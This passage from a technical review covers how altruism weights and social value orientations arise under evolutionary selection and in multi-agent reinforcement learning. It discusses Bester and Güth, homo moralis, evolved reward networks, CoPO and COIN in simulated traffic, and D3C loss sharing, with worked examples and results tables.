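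At k = −0.5, the partner's response lowers the altruist's payoff. A spiteful player works harder than a selfish one, and its partner responds by working less, which leaves more for the spiteful player. Selection on individual payoffs therefore leads to spite, even though two spiteful players earn less than two selfish ones, and two players with a weight of 1/3 would earn more than either pair, at 16.41 each.

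Even with complements, the stable weight is lower than the weight that would be best for the pair. At k = 0.5, each player could earn 50 if both had a weight of 1, and the stable weight closes about 44% of the gap between selfish play and that maximum. Much larger weights can do harm. If both players had a weight of 3 at the same k, each would always want to work harder than the other, and their efforts would grow without limit. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria of Two Player Quadratic Games* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) works out when this happens in a wider class of games.

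Bester and Güth also extended their argument to other payoffs. Within their range of weights, altruism can be stable only if the players' actions are complements, and selfishness only if they are substitutes, whether the actions help or harm the other player. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's advice to be prosocial in stag hunts, where one player's decision to hunt makes hunting more attractive to the other.

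Cleaning the river in Cleanup probably works the other way. It helps everyone, but the more one agent cleans, the less the others need to. If an agent were known to care about others, its partners would leave the cleaning to it, so on this theory selection would not favour that agent.

### When partners cannot see preferences

All of this depends on the second step, in which the partner responds to the player's weight. If the partner cannot see the weight, it cannot respond to it, and a change in a affects the player's payoff only by −aky · dx. This is zero only when a is zero, so pure selfishness is the best preference whatever the value of k.

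For example, when k = 0.5, everyone in a population with a weight of 1/3 chooses an effort of 7.5 and earns 46.88. A selfish newcomer that nobody recognizes as selfish chooses 6.88 and earns 47.27, so selfishness spreads. In a selfish population, an unrecognized altruist earns 44.14 while the others earn 44.44, so altruism does not spread.

Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved more general versions of this. If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the game in extrinsic payoffs, where nobody could earn more by acting differently. The outcome is the same as if selection acted directly on behaviour. But if preferences are visible, selfishness is rarely the best choice. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game a player gains from having preferences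 that differ somewhat from its actual payoffs.

Explaining altruism by its visibility therefore also requires explaining why selfish players cannot fake it. A selfish player that passed for an altruist would earn the same 47.27 as the unrecognized newcomer. According to 鵜野, Bester and Güth rely on Frank's argument that people give away their feelings through their breathing, voice and facial muscles. Learning agents have no such signs, but over a long episode a partner may partly infer an agent's weights from its behaviour, as Baker's agents seem to do. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) adapts the theory to preferences that others can observe only imperfectly.

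### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden altruism can also survive if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. This happens when relatives interact, or people who share a region, a school or a religion. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which for a rare type is the probability that one member meets another. It is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

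Write π(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against y. In a population where everyone plays x, a rare newcomer that plays y earns on average

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

The first term covers a newcomer's meetings with residents, and the second covers its meetings with its own kind. The population can resist every newcomer if no y gives a higher value than x. Alger and Weibull show that individuals will play such an x if they want to maximize this expression. They call individuals with preferences of this form *homo moralis*. Such individuals put some weight on their own payoff and the remaining weight, called the degree of morality, on the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. The stable degree of morality equals σ.

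Selfishness is the special case where σ is 0. If σ is even slightly positive and players affect one another's payoffs, selfishness is unstable under fairly mild conditions.

Preferences of this kind concern a hypothetical outcome, whereas an altruism weight applies to the partner's actual reward, but both lead to the same behaviour in Bester and Güth's game. A short calculation shows that players with these preferences choose an effort of m / (2 − k(1 + σ)), the same as players with an altruism weight of σ. If σ is 1/3, selection favours behaviour that matches a weight of 1/3, whether k is positive or negative. At k = −0.5, hidden preferences and assortment of σ = 1/3 therefore lead to altruism, while players who meet at random and can see each other's preferences evolve towards spite.

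Alger and Weibull use an experiment by Charness and Rabin (2002) to indicate roughly how large the weight might be in people. About half the participants gave up 25 units of money so that another person would gain 350. If well-being rises with the logarithm of money, a degree of morality of 0.15 leads to a sacrifice of about 27 units.

### One stable weight or a lasting mixture

In Bester and Güth's game, the population settles on a single altruism weight because that weight is the best reply to itself. A mixture of types lasts if each type does better than the others when it is rare.

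For example, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, agents at 0° always defect and agents at 45° always cooperate. If the population contains only these two types, a rare cooperator among defectors earns 3σ on average and the defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread if σ is above 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 − 4σ and the cooperators earn 3, so defectors spread if σ is below 1/2. Between these values, each type spreads when rare, so neither can take over. At σ = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators, and both types earn 1.8.

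This mixture depends on each agent having only one way to behave. If a newcomer had an intermediate orientation and cooperated half the time, it would earn 1.9 when rare, so it could invade.

In Chicken, selection can produce a mixture of orientations even when players meet at random. With the payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues used, an agent with an orientation above about 63° always cooperates, and one below about −22° always defects. In a population of only these two kinds, selection leads to equal numbers of each, and everyone earns 2.5 on average. Selfish agents who each cooperate half the time also average 2.5. When preferences are hidden, selection therefore determines how often agents cooperate, but not whether they share one orientation or have several. Similarly, Alger and Weibull note that if newcomers with different preferences behave just as the residents do, both groups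 earn the same and selection favors neither.

If the agents can see one another's orientations, the altruists disappear from this mixture. A selfish newcomer defects on the altruists, cooperates with the competitive agents and earns 3.5. As selfish agents become common, the altruists do worse than everyone else. The population settles into a lasting mixture of 4/9 selfish and 5/9 competitive agents, assuming that two selfish agents who meet each cooperate half the time. The average payoff drops to 2.22.

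### Evolving a reward network

Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind put learning agents under selection in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. They kept a population of 50 agents and ran 500 episodes of Harvest or Cleanup in parallel, each with five players. An agent learned from its extrinsic reward plus an intrinsic reward, which a very small neural network (the reward network) computed from all five players' rewards:

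intrinsic reward = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f lists the five players' recent rewards, with the agent's own always first. The lists w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights, and w₁·f is the weighted sum of the rewards. Including the v and b terms, the network has 14 numbers that can evolve. If only the w₁ term or only the w₂ term is active, the formula works much like ordinary altruism weights. If both are active, how much an agent values another's reward can change with how much the players have been collecting.

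Wang and colleagues smooth the rewards over time, as McKee and colleagues did. In the main version, the program keeps a running total for each player, multiplies it by 0.975 at every step and adds the new reward, so an apple's influence halves in about 27 steps. In another version, f contains the rewards each player expects in the near future.

The agents' policies learned in every episode, while their reward networks changed slowly through selection. The program scored each agent by a running average of its extrinsic return over roughly the last thousand episodes. It copied successful agents and occasionally raised or lowered the numbers in their reward networks by 0.1. Each copy also inherited its parent's learned policy. Selection acted on the agents' learning rate as well as their motives.

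Wang and colleagues compared two ways of forming groups. Random matchmaking could put any five agents together, while assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, agents that earned less than their group's average counted as cooperative. This measure is crude because an agent may also earn little through lack of skill.

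Wang and colleagues also compared individual reward networks, which each agent carried and passed on to its copies, with shared ones. The shared networks formed a separate population, from which the program drew one in each episode and gave it to all five players. It scored each player's policy on that player's own return and the reward network on the group's total. They give numerical results only for the baseline without reward networks and plot the other results as curves.

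| Reward network | Matchmaking | Collective return in Cleanup | Collective return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | As the baseline | As the baseline |
| Individual | Random | No better than the baseline | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with assortative matchmaking | As high as with assortative matchmaking |

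The best conditions matched the returns of Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents.

### Why shared networks succeeded

Individual reward networks failed under random matchmaking, as the theory predicts for hidden preferences. An agent could not directly see the others' reward networks or recognize players from earlier episodes. If its own network made it clean the river, the other players collected more apples and left more copies. Wang and colleagues found that individual networks tended to evolve selfishly. The moderate gain in Harvest does not necessarily mean that the agents became altruistic, because an intrinsic reward can also help a selfish agent learn, for example by making the delayed harm of stripping the orchard easier to notice.

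Assortative matchmaking grouped cooperative agents together, but it worked only when combined with reward networks. Without them, an agent learned only from the apples it collected itself, so it had no lasting reason to clean or to limit its harvesting. In theory, sorting can favour cooperation even if selection acts directly on behaviour. Here, learning within each agent's lifetime probably eroded cooperative behaviour faster than selection could preserve it. Selection could preserve the reward networks because learning could not overwrite them.

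Assortative matchmaking also needs an honest signal of cooperativeness. In this experiment, the program sorted agents by their measured behaviour, so an agent could not gain by pretending to be cooperative. Wang and colleagues consider the need for such a signal a serious limitation because one is rarely available, and they designed the shared networks to work without it.

In Alger and Weibull's terms, sharing a reward network within a group makes assortment between reward networks complete, because a generous network is only ever grouped with copies of itself. It never loses out to a selfish network in the same group, and it survives if the groups that use it do well. Scoring the shared network on the group's total return adds little, since the five players' average return is a fifth of that total. The policies are still matched at random and compete for individual return, but all five learn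 from the same kind of effective reward.

The experiment with shared networks therefore resembles a search for the best common reward function, with the group's return as the outer objective. Its success is not an example of altruism surviving selection on individual payoffs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could represent a human cultural norm, which spreads or dies out depending on how well the groups that follow it do.

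Using expected rewards gave lower and less stable returns than smoothing over past rewards, though with a shared network it still beat the baseline. Wang and colleagues think this is because an agent must learn to predict rewards before its predictions can help others. In Harvest, agents using expected rewards also fined each other more often, as did agents with individual networks. Each fine deducted 50 points, so the extra fines explain much of the difference in returns.

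The error bands in the plots show variation among the agents in a population, not among repeated runs of evolution, so they do not show how reliable these results are. A second run might have produced different networks. The agents also knew every player's rewards exactly, which would rarely be true outside a simulation.

### What the evolved networks responded to

Wang and colleagues examined the shared networks that had evolved in the version with past rewards. In Cleanup, one of the two v terms had shrunk to nearly zero, leaving a single weighted sum. They conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. This is close to the fixed altruism weight of earlier experiments, except that selection determined its size.

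In Harvest, both v terms were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex reward to keep one another from over-harvesting. A network of this form could reward an agent when the group collects apples slowly and penalize it when the group collects them quickly. It could also compare an agent's own apples with those of the others, as inequity aversion does. The signs of v are not enough to tell which of these the network did, because that also depends on w and b.

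The weights in w₁ and w₂ were positive but otherwise arbitrary. An agent's own reward always came first in the list of rewards, but a different random player filled each of the other positions in every episode, so treating those positions differently would have brought little benefit. Selection could therefore produce a general attitude towards other players, but not separate weights for particular partners.

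### The conjecture that selection favours mixed populations

In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, a survey of work by the DeepMind team that includes several of these researchers, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) refer to the high returns of McKee and colleagues' populations with mixed social value orientations. They suggest that "it is possible evolutionary pressure selects for such heterogeneity", but report no experiment on it.

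McKee and colleagues' experiment could not test the conjecture, because each agent kept its orientation throughout and none reproduced. More recent work with unequal weights, such as Gao and Ventresca's networks of agents, also fixes the weights in advance. Wang and colleagues did let motives evolve, but their two successful conditions grouped similar agents, either by matching cooperators with each other (assortative matchmaking) or by giving all five players identical motives through a shared network. Uniform motives can therefore do well in both games. This does not refute the conjecture, because a shared network rules out a mixed group.

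Gemp and colleagues base the conjecture on the "high fitness" of diverse populations, but a population can do well as a whole while selection changes its mix of agents. In the two successful populations that McKee and colleagues examined, agents with higher target angles also had higher observed angles, meaning they earned less relative to their groupmates than agents with lower angles did. If agents left copies in proportion to their own returns, the lower angles would probably spread and the population's average angle would fall. This would matter in Cleanup, where mixed populations with a mean of 45° or less collected almost nothing.

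The conjecture is more plausible if whole populations compete and the more productive ones replace the others. Even then, the evidence supports mixed populations only in Cleanup, because uniform altruists earned more in HarvestPatch. Under selection on individual returns, a mixture would last only if agents of each orientation did better when they were rare. In Cleanup, for example, cleaners would have to earn more than harvesters when almost no other agents clean, and less when many do.

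Researchers could test whether selection favours a variety of orientations by letting the orientation angles mutate, copying agents according to their own returns, and starting from both uniform and mixed populations. If it does, the spread of angles should grow in the uniform populations and persist in the mixed ones. The test would also need a control in which the angles mutate but returns do not affect which agents are copied, because mutation alone creates some spread.

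## A learned distribution of orientations in simulated traffic

Selection finds altruism weights by trial and error, copying the agents that do well. When agents learn by gradient steps, a designer can instead calculate which way to move the weights. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) did this for simulated traffic in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*. In their method, CoPO, every car draws its orientation from a bell curve. McKee and colleagues had set the mean and standard deviation by hand, whereas CoPO adjusts them during training to raise the total reward of all cars.

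Traffic is a mixed-motive problem because two cars can compete for a gap one moment and need each other to hold back the next. Peng and colleagues argue that cars trained only on their own reward become aggressive, while cars trained on everyone's summed reward may sacrifice themselves in ways no real driver would. They wanted to weight a car's own reward against the others' somewhere between these extremes.

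### Sharing rewards with nearby cars

A car earns reward for progress towards its destination, plus a final bonus or penalty depending on how its trip ends. Its effective reward is a weighted sum of its own reward and the average reward of the cars within 10 metres. An angle φ sets the weights. Peng and colleagues call it the local coordination factor and let it range from −90° to 90°. A car's neighbours change as it drives, so its effective reward never depends on any one other car for long.

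In a first experiment on a simplified roundabout, each car received a random angle between 0° and 90° as an input in every episode, much as Baker's agents received their weights. The researchers then tested the trained cars by giving them all the same angle. The success rate peaked at a certain angle, but finding the best angle by hand for every scenario is laborious, so they had the program learn it.

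In the full method, each new car draws φ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training starts with μ at 0 and σ at 0.1, so the first cars are nearly selfish.

### The meta-gradient

The program has to find out how a change in the angle would affect the reward of all cars. The angle has no direct effect on that reward. It changes how the policy learns, and the new policy changes how the cars drive. The calculation follows this chain for a policy with parameters θ:

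1. The cars drive with the current policy. From the recorded data, the program estimates g_own, the rate at which a car's own reward changes with θ, and g_near, the same rate for its neighbours' average reward.
2. With a learning rate of α, the policy update is θ_new = θ + α(cos φ · g_own + sin φ · g_near).
3. Differentiating this with respect to φ shows how a slightly larger angle would have changed the update: dθ_new/dφ = α(−sin φ · g_own + cos φ · g_near).
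4. The program also estimates g_all, the rate at which the average reward of all cars changes with θ_new.
5. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is g_all · dθ_new/dφ. If it is positive, the program raises the angle, and if it is negative, the program lowers it.

Suppose only two cars are on the road, and each yields at a junction with probability θ, currently 0.5. Yielding more often lowers a car's own reward at a rate of 1 and raises the other car's at a rate of 3, so their average reward rises at a rate of 1. Let φ be 10° and α be 0.1. The weighted gradient is −0.98 + 0.52 = −0.46, and the update lowers θ to 0.454. At this angle, the cars learn to yield less, although yielding more would raise their average reward.

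The third step gives 0.1 · (0.17 + 2.95) = 0.31 per radian, or about 0.0055 per degree. Since g_all is 1, the meta-gradient is also 0.0055 per degree, and the program raises the angle. Repeating the update at 11° confirms this, giving a θ of 0.459 instead of 0.454. Above about 18°, the update makes yielding more likely. If the cars later yield so often that traffic suffers, g_all becomes negative and the same formula lowers the angle.

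A real driving policy has thousands of parameters, so the product in the last step becomes a dot product. It is positive if a larger angle would move the policy in a direction that helps everyone. Because cars enter and leave during an episode, Peng and colleagues credit each car with the average reward of all cars on the road during its trip, and prove that these credits add up to the total reward. The calculation covers only the next policy update, so it ignores any effect of the angle on later learning.

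### Success on five kinds of road

The experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the policy controls steering and acceleration directly. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination, and fails if it crashes or leaves the road. A new car then replaces it, but for two seconds the old one remains where it stopped, as an obstacle. In the Tollgate scenario, cars must also stop for three seconds at a gate, and in the Parking Lot they can reverse to make room for others.

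The table gives the percentage of cars that succeeded, averaged over eight training runs. The first three learners are selfish. The second also gives its critic (the network that estimates future reward) the average state of nearby cars. The third starts with a quarter of the cars and adds the rest in stages.

| Scenario, starting number of cars | Selfish | Selfish, shared critic | Selfish, cars added in stages | Angles fixed around 0° | Neighbours' reward only | Learned angles |
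|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, 40 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection, 30 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate, 40 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 73.7 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck, 20 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| Parking Lot, 10 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

Learned angles gave the highest success rate in every scenario. The largest gain was at the Intersection, which has no traffic lights, so cars have to work out who goes first. Selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked it. In the Roundabout, learned angles beat selfish cars by only 2.9 points. A Welch test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08 for that difference, if the reported spreads are standard deviations.

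When Peng and colleagues trained cars directly on the average reward of all cars, no car succeeded in any scenario. They attributed this to the credit assignment problem. The meta-gradient uses the same average, but only to adjust two numbers. The policy still learns from the rewards of a few nearby cars.

The fixed angles in the table are a weak test of whether learning the angle is worthwhile, because they came from the starting distribution, which had a mean of 0° and a spread of 0.1. The comparison shows that moving away from near-selfishness helped, but not that a learned angle beats a well-chosen fixed one. The first experiment had already suggested that a good common angle exists, so the researchers could have trained all cars at several fixed angles, such as 15°, 30° and 45°, and compared the results with those from the learned distribution.

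### The angles that training produced

Peng and colleagues plot the learned mean and spread as curves but do not list the final values for each scenario. The mean rose gradually in all five scenarios, though at different speeds, while the spread shrank. The axis for the mean ends at 0.5, and the axis for the spread runs from 0.08 to 0.1.

The paper doesn't give the unit for these orientations. A mean of 0.5 would be about 29° if the unit is radians, or 45° if it is a fraction of a right angle. Either way, the mean stayed well below the angle for a team reward, which would be about 72° or more for a car with three neighbours. A spread of 0.1 would be 5.7° or 9°, which is within the range of spreads in McKee and colleagues' bell curves.

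The final means may not be the best ones. One run allows about 4,900 updates of the distribution at a learning rate of 0.0001. If the program used an optimizer that normalizes its step size, as many do, the mean could hardly have moved beyond 0.5. Longer training might have produced more altruistic cars.

Peng and colleagues conclude that less noise in the angles improves the global reward, but the shrinking spread may not show that traffic works better when drivers have similar orientations. They describe the policy network's input as the car's local observation, which consists of its own state, its route and its distance to nearby objects. If the angle is not part of this input, a car cannot act on the orientation it has drawn. All cars then follow the same policy, and their different angles affect only that policy's training.

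In this case, we can calculate what the spread does. Ignoring the limits that the algorithm places on large updates, and measuring angles in radians, the average update over many draws is

e^(−σ²/2) · α(cos μ · g_own + sin μ · g_near)

The mean alone sets the balance between a car's own reward and its neighbours' rewards. The spread only makes the update smaller, by about half a percent at σ = 0.1. When the update helps the cars overall, a smaller spread helps slightly more because it makes the step larger. Training would therefore shrink the spread even if differences between drivers had no effect on traffic.

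The trained cars queued, yielded, cut in, overtook slow cars and reversed to make room. If they all shared one policy without seeing their angles, this variety came from their situations rather than from differences in orientation. CoPO is therefore better evidence that a program can learn a useful average weight than that a mixed population drives better than a uniform one.

### Crashes, efficiency and a selfish learner that did better

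Peng and colleagues also measured safety and efficiency, but show them only in plots rescaled to the best and worst results. CoPO did best on both, especially safety. In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran CoPO with its official code and published unscaled figures for three of the scenarios. They trained each method eight times and tested every trained policy in 20 episodes.

Each cell below gives the percentage of cars that succeeded, the percentage that collided, and efficiency (successes minus failures in 1,000 steps). PPO is the learning algorithm that CoPO builds on, and TD3 is another learning algorithm.

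| Learner | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, PPO | 70.0 / 18.0 / 42.7 | 67.0 / 10.5 / 40.2 | 71.5 / 11.1 / 34.1 |
| PPO with shared critic | 65.7 / 24.4 / 38.0 | 71.6 / 20.2 / 45.8 | 70.1 / 14.2 / 33.7 |
| CoPO | 75.2 / 16.4 / 49.2 | 69.0 / 11.8 / 43.2 | 70.6 / 10.6 / 30.8 |
| Selfish, TD3 | 72.7 / 21.8 / 59.6 | 81.1 / 12.1 / 64.9 | 87.9 / 6.6 / 84.4 |
| COIN | 88.8 / 3.9 / 68.6 | 90.7 / 3.2 / 80.7 | 96.3 / 1.6 / 96.9 |

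CoPO's success rate was 5.2 points higher than selfish PPO's at the Intersection, far below the original lead of 18.5 points, and 2 points higher in the Roundabout. Its lead disappeared in the Bottleneck. Selfish cars trained with TD3 succeeded far more often than CoPO's cars in the Roundabout and the Bottleneck. At the Intersection, they had a slightly lower success rate and more collisions, but more of them got through in total.

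On these roads, the learning algorithm mattered more than the learned orientation. One reason may be that much courteous driving also benefits the driver. Peng and colleagues point out that yielding delays a car slightly but can prevent a crash that would end its trip. A selfish learner that plans well enough can discover this by itself. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in showing the older method's limits, but the strong result for selfish TD3 did not favour their own method.

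COIN uses a fixed altruism weight instead of learning one. Each car maximizes its own reward plus the average reward of all cars. With 30 cars, this is equivalent to an orientation of about 43° towards the average of the others. COIN estimates how much a car's action contributed to the average by subtracting a prediction that ignores that action. Its critic also models how cars affect one another. COIN differs from CoPO in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the weight, but its results show that a hand-set weight can work very well if agents can estimate how their own actions contributed to the group's reward.

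The results also depend on traffic density and on the radius within which cars count as neighbours. In a UCLA student project, *Multi-Agent Traffic Learning based on MARL* (2022), CoPO had success rates of 85.7% at the Intersection and 88.1% in the Roundabout with only 20 cars, and success generally fell as the students added more. Success was highest with a neighbourhood radius of 40 metres, four times the original.

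### Tests with rule-based drivers

Peng and colleagues tested their cars with unfamiliar drivers by replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the cars with ones that followed hand-written rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. The table shows success rates with no rule-based cars and with three quarters of the cars rule-based.

| Scenario | Selfish, none | Selfish, three quarters | CoPO, none | CoPO, three quarters |
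|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 50.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 40.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| Parking Lot | 61.1 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 38.5 |

CoPO held up much better than selfish training in three scenarios, most clearly at the Tollgate. In the Parking Lot, however, its success rate fell by 26.5 points, to below that of the selfish cars. Cars there often have to reverse or wait for each other, so the CoPO cars may have come to rely on cooperation that the rule-based cars did not provide.

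Peng and colleagues credit the distribution of angles for this robustness, but they did not test cars trained at the same mean angle without the spread. More considerate driving alone could explain the result, since a car that leaves room for others is less likely to crash into an unfamiliar one. It is also unclear whether the success rates include the rule-based cars. If they do, they partly measure how well the rules work. The cars were tested only on the roads they had trained on, as the project's code page, decisionforce's *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, confirms.

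### What a global objective assumes

CoPO suits a simulator, where one designer controls all the cars. The designer decides that all rewards count equally, and the learned angles apply to every car. A car that could choose its own angle might gain by lowering it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. CoPO prevents this only because the cars cannot set μ and σ.

The objective also doesn't account for how the total is divided, and the published measures of success, safety and efficiency don't show how evenly the cars shared the delays.

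Training also assumes that the program can read every car's reward. A trained car drives from its local observation alone, but anyone who trained cars among real drivers would lack those drivers' rewards. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a driver usually can't see where another driver wants to go, so a realistic driver's altruism can apply only to things it can infer, such as the other's safety and comfort. CoPO rewards cars for their neighbours' progress towards destinations that, on this argument, a real driver would not know.

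### Orientations in traffic with human drivers

Later work has not consistently adopted learned distributions. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), which also uses MetaDrive, mixes individual and team reward with a single coefficient. *Learn2Drive* (2025) gives an automated car among human-driven ones an angle between 0° and 90°, which lets it adjust its behaviour to traffic conditions. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), finds that reinforcement learning for mixed traffic has focused much more on controlling one car than on generating varied drivers around it. It lists generalization to unseen environments as a remaining challenge.

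Recordings of real traffic suggest that a driver may not have a single orientation. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers angles from the movements of cars on the I-80 motorway in California. In one merge, both cars' estimated angles began near 0°. One rose to just under 45°, while the other rose and then fell back towards 22.5° as its driver again put their own progress first. The inferred angles may partly reflect the situation, since a driver who slows to avoid a collision looks considerate whatever their motive. CoPO instead draws one angle for a whole trip, because its designers expected predicting a new angle at every step to make the training signal too noisy.

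*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models people's orientations instead of measuring them. It analyses congestion at a bottleneck where human drivers range from altruistic to competitive and automated cars weigh their own delay against the delay they cause.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use the same idea of delay caused, but with cars that learn. Simulated people first settle on their usual routes through a real city's road network. Some of them then switch to automated cars, which learn new routes, while the remaining people keep choosing routes with fixed probabilities. An automated car i receives the reward

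rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ

where eᵢ is its travel time and mᵢ is the total delay it causes to everyone else. To find mᵢ, the program repeats the day's traffic without that car. The others' travel times in the repeated run don't depend on which route the car chose, so subtracting them leaves its preferences unchanged. β is therefore an ordinary altruism weight on the sum of the others' travel times, but the signal contains only what the car itself caused.

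With 40% automated cars in Ingolstadt, selfish routing raised other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%, and adding the social term cut the increase to 1.1%. It also shortened the automated cars' trips. A higher β could help human drivers further but lengthen trips for automated cars and for traffic as a whole. Psarou and colleagues set β by hand. The study measured delays for the same simulated drivers the automated cars had learned among, so it did not test how the cars would affect unfamiliar drivers.

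Rerunning each simulated day once for every automated car would take four million extra simulations with 400 cars and 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social term only to the cars whose route choices changed total travel time the most, and left the others selfish. This mixed population performed about as well as one in which every automated car had the social term.

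## Agents that mix their rewards to reduce the cost of selfishness

In CoPO, a designer's program adjusts one distribution of orientations for all the cars. In *D3C* (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), by Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), each agent instead adjusts its own set of weights while it learns to act. The agents start out almost selfish and adjust their weights to reduce an estimate of how much the group loses through selfishness.

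### The price of anarchy on a small road network

The usual measure of that loss is the price of anarchy. If agents have losses to minimize, such as travel times, it is

ρ = (total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium) / (lowest possible total loss)

When outcomes are measured in rewards, the price of anarchy is the best total reward divided by the total reward in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that selfishness does not reduce the group's total reward.

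Gemp and colleagues' first test is a road network with Braess's paradox, in which an added road slows everyone down. Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. These travel times, in minutes, reproduce the commutes in the paper:

- S to A, and B to E: 10 times the number of drivers on the road
- A to E, and S to B: 45, however many drivers there are
- A to B, the added road: 0

Without the added road, two drivers go each way, and each takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The group cannot do better, so ρ is 1. With the road open, a driver can go from S to A to B to E. This replaces a 45-minute road with one that takes at most 40 minutes, which saves at least 5 minutes whatever the others do. All four drivers therefore take the shortcut, and each takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. They could still split evenly and take 65 minutes, so ρ is 80/65, or about 1.23.

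Altruism weights can undo the delay that the shortcut causes. When everyone is on the shortcut, a driver who takes the old road from A to E loses 5 minutes but saves each of the three others 10. With a weight above 1/6 on every other driver's time, two drivers therefore leave the shortcut, one for each old route. The average falls to 67.5 minutes, which is most of the possible improvement. An even split between the old routes would lower it to 65, but keeping drivers there requires nearly equal weights, above 3/4, because a driver who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes and delays only two others, by 10 minutes each.

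### How agents adjust their weights

D3C arranges the weights in a square table. Row i shows how agent i divides its own loss among all the agents, including itself. The entries in each row are never negative and add up to 1, so mixing leaves the total loss unchanged. Column i shows how much of each agent's loss goes to agent i, which learns from the sum of these shares. Each agent controls its own row, but the other agents' rows determine how much it cares about their losses. At the start, every agent keeps 99% of its own loss.

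Gemp and colleagues compare handing a loss to another agent with stealing, but doing so also gives the recipient a reason to reduce that loss. When agents have rewards instead of losses, the same scheme is reward sharing. The researchers also tried the reverse arrangement, in which each agent chose which losses to take on, but it made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

Computing the true price of anarchy is intractable in general, so D3C uses a local version. It covers only the short stretch between the agents' current strategies and the ones they will have after the next learning step. Every agent's step lowers its own mixed loss if the others stand still, so on this stretch the equilibrium is at the far end. If the total loss nevertheless rises along the way, the best point is the start, and the local price of anarchy is the total at the end divided by the total at the start. That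 ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio for any single agent. Gemp and colleagues prove a bound of this kind through the theory of smooth games, in which players have a limited effect on one another:

local ρ ≤ maxᵢ { 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μ̄ · fᵢ)) }

Here fᵢ is agent i's mixed loss, Δt is the learning step size, and ∇fᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the agent's own strategy. The first term after the zero is the proportional rate at which the agent's loss is rising. The second term is a margin that shrinks as the user raises the constant μ̄. The bound requires positive losses, slopes that change gradually (the Lipschitz condition), and steps small enough that terms of order Δt² are negligible. Gemp and colleagues show that the bound is exact in one example but do not expect it to be tight in general.

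Each agent updates its row by gradient descent on its own term of the bound. Like CoPO's meta-gradient, this gradient runs through the learning step that the weights influence. An optional penalty pulls each row back towards selfishness, but the researchers set it to zero or almost zero. They also dropped the logarithm and replaced the margin with a constant, ε, so that losses could be negative. They argue that the ratio was somewhat arbitrary anyway. Adding 100 minutes to every driver's journey in the Braess network would lower ρ from 1.23 to 180/165, or 1.09, without changing anyone's choices.

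The rule is easiest to follow in their two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player picks a number x, where 0 is full defection, and has a loss of x² + (1 − y)², where y is the other player's number. Selfish players end up at 0 and lose 1 each, although they would lose only 0.5 each if both chose 1/2. If both start at 0.9, their losses first fall from 0.82 to 0.5, and the weights barely change. Below 1/2 the losses rise, and the weights begin to change. When both players are at 0.25, a selfish player's loss rises at a rate of 0.5. If one player hands over a tenth of its loss to the other, the other moves towards defection more slowly, and the first player's mixed loss rises at a rate of only 0.27.

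Gemp and colleagues call this "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift", after win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player repeats a move that earned a high payoff and changes one that did not. The two rules differ after mutual defection. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both treat the low payoff as a failure and switch to cooperation. D3C agents respond to changes in their loss rather than its level. If they have already settled into mutual defection, their losses are high but steady, so they leave the weights unchanged when ε is zero.

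### Random trials in place of gradients

To compute the exact gradient, an agent has to differentiate through the other agents' losses, which a reinforcement learner usually cannot do. It experiments with its weights instead:

1. The agent shifts the logarithms of its weights a little in a random direction and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
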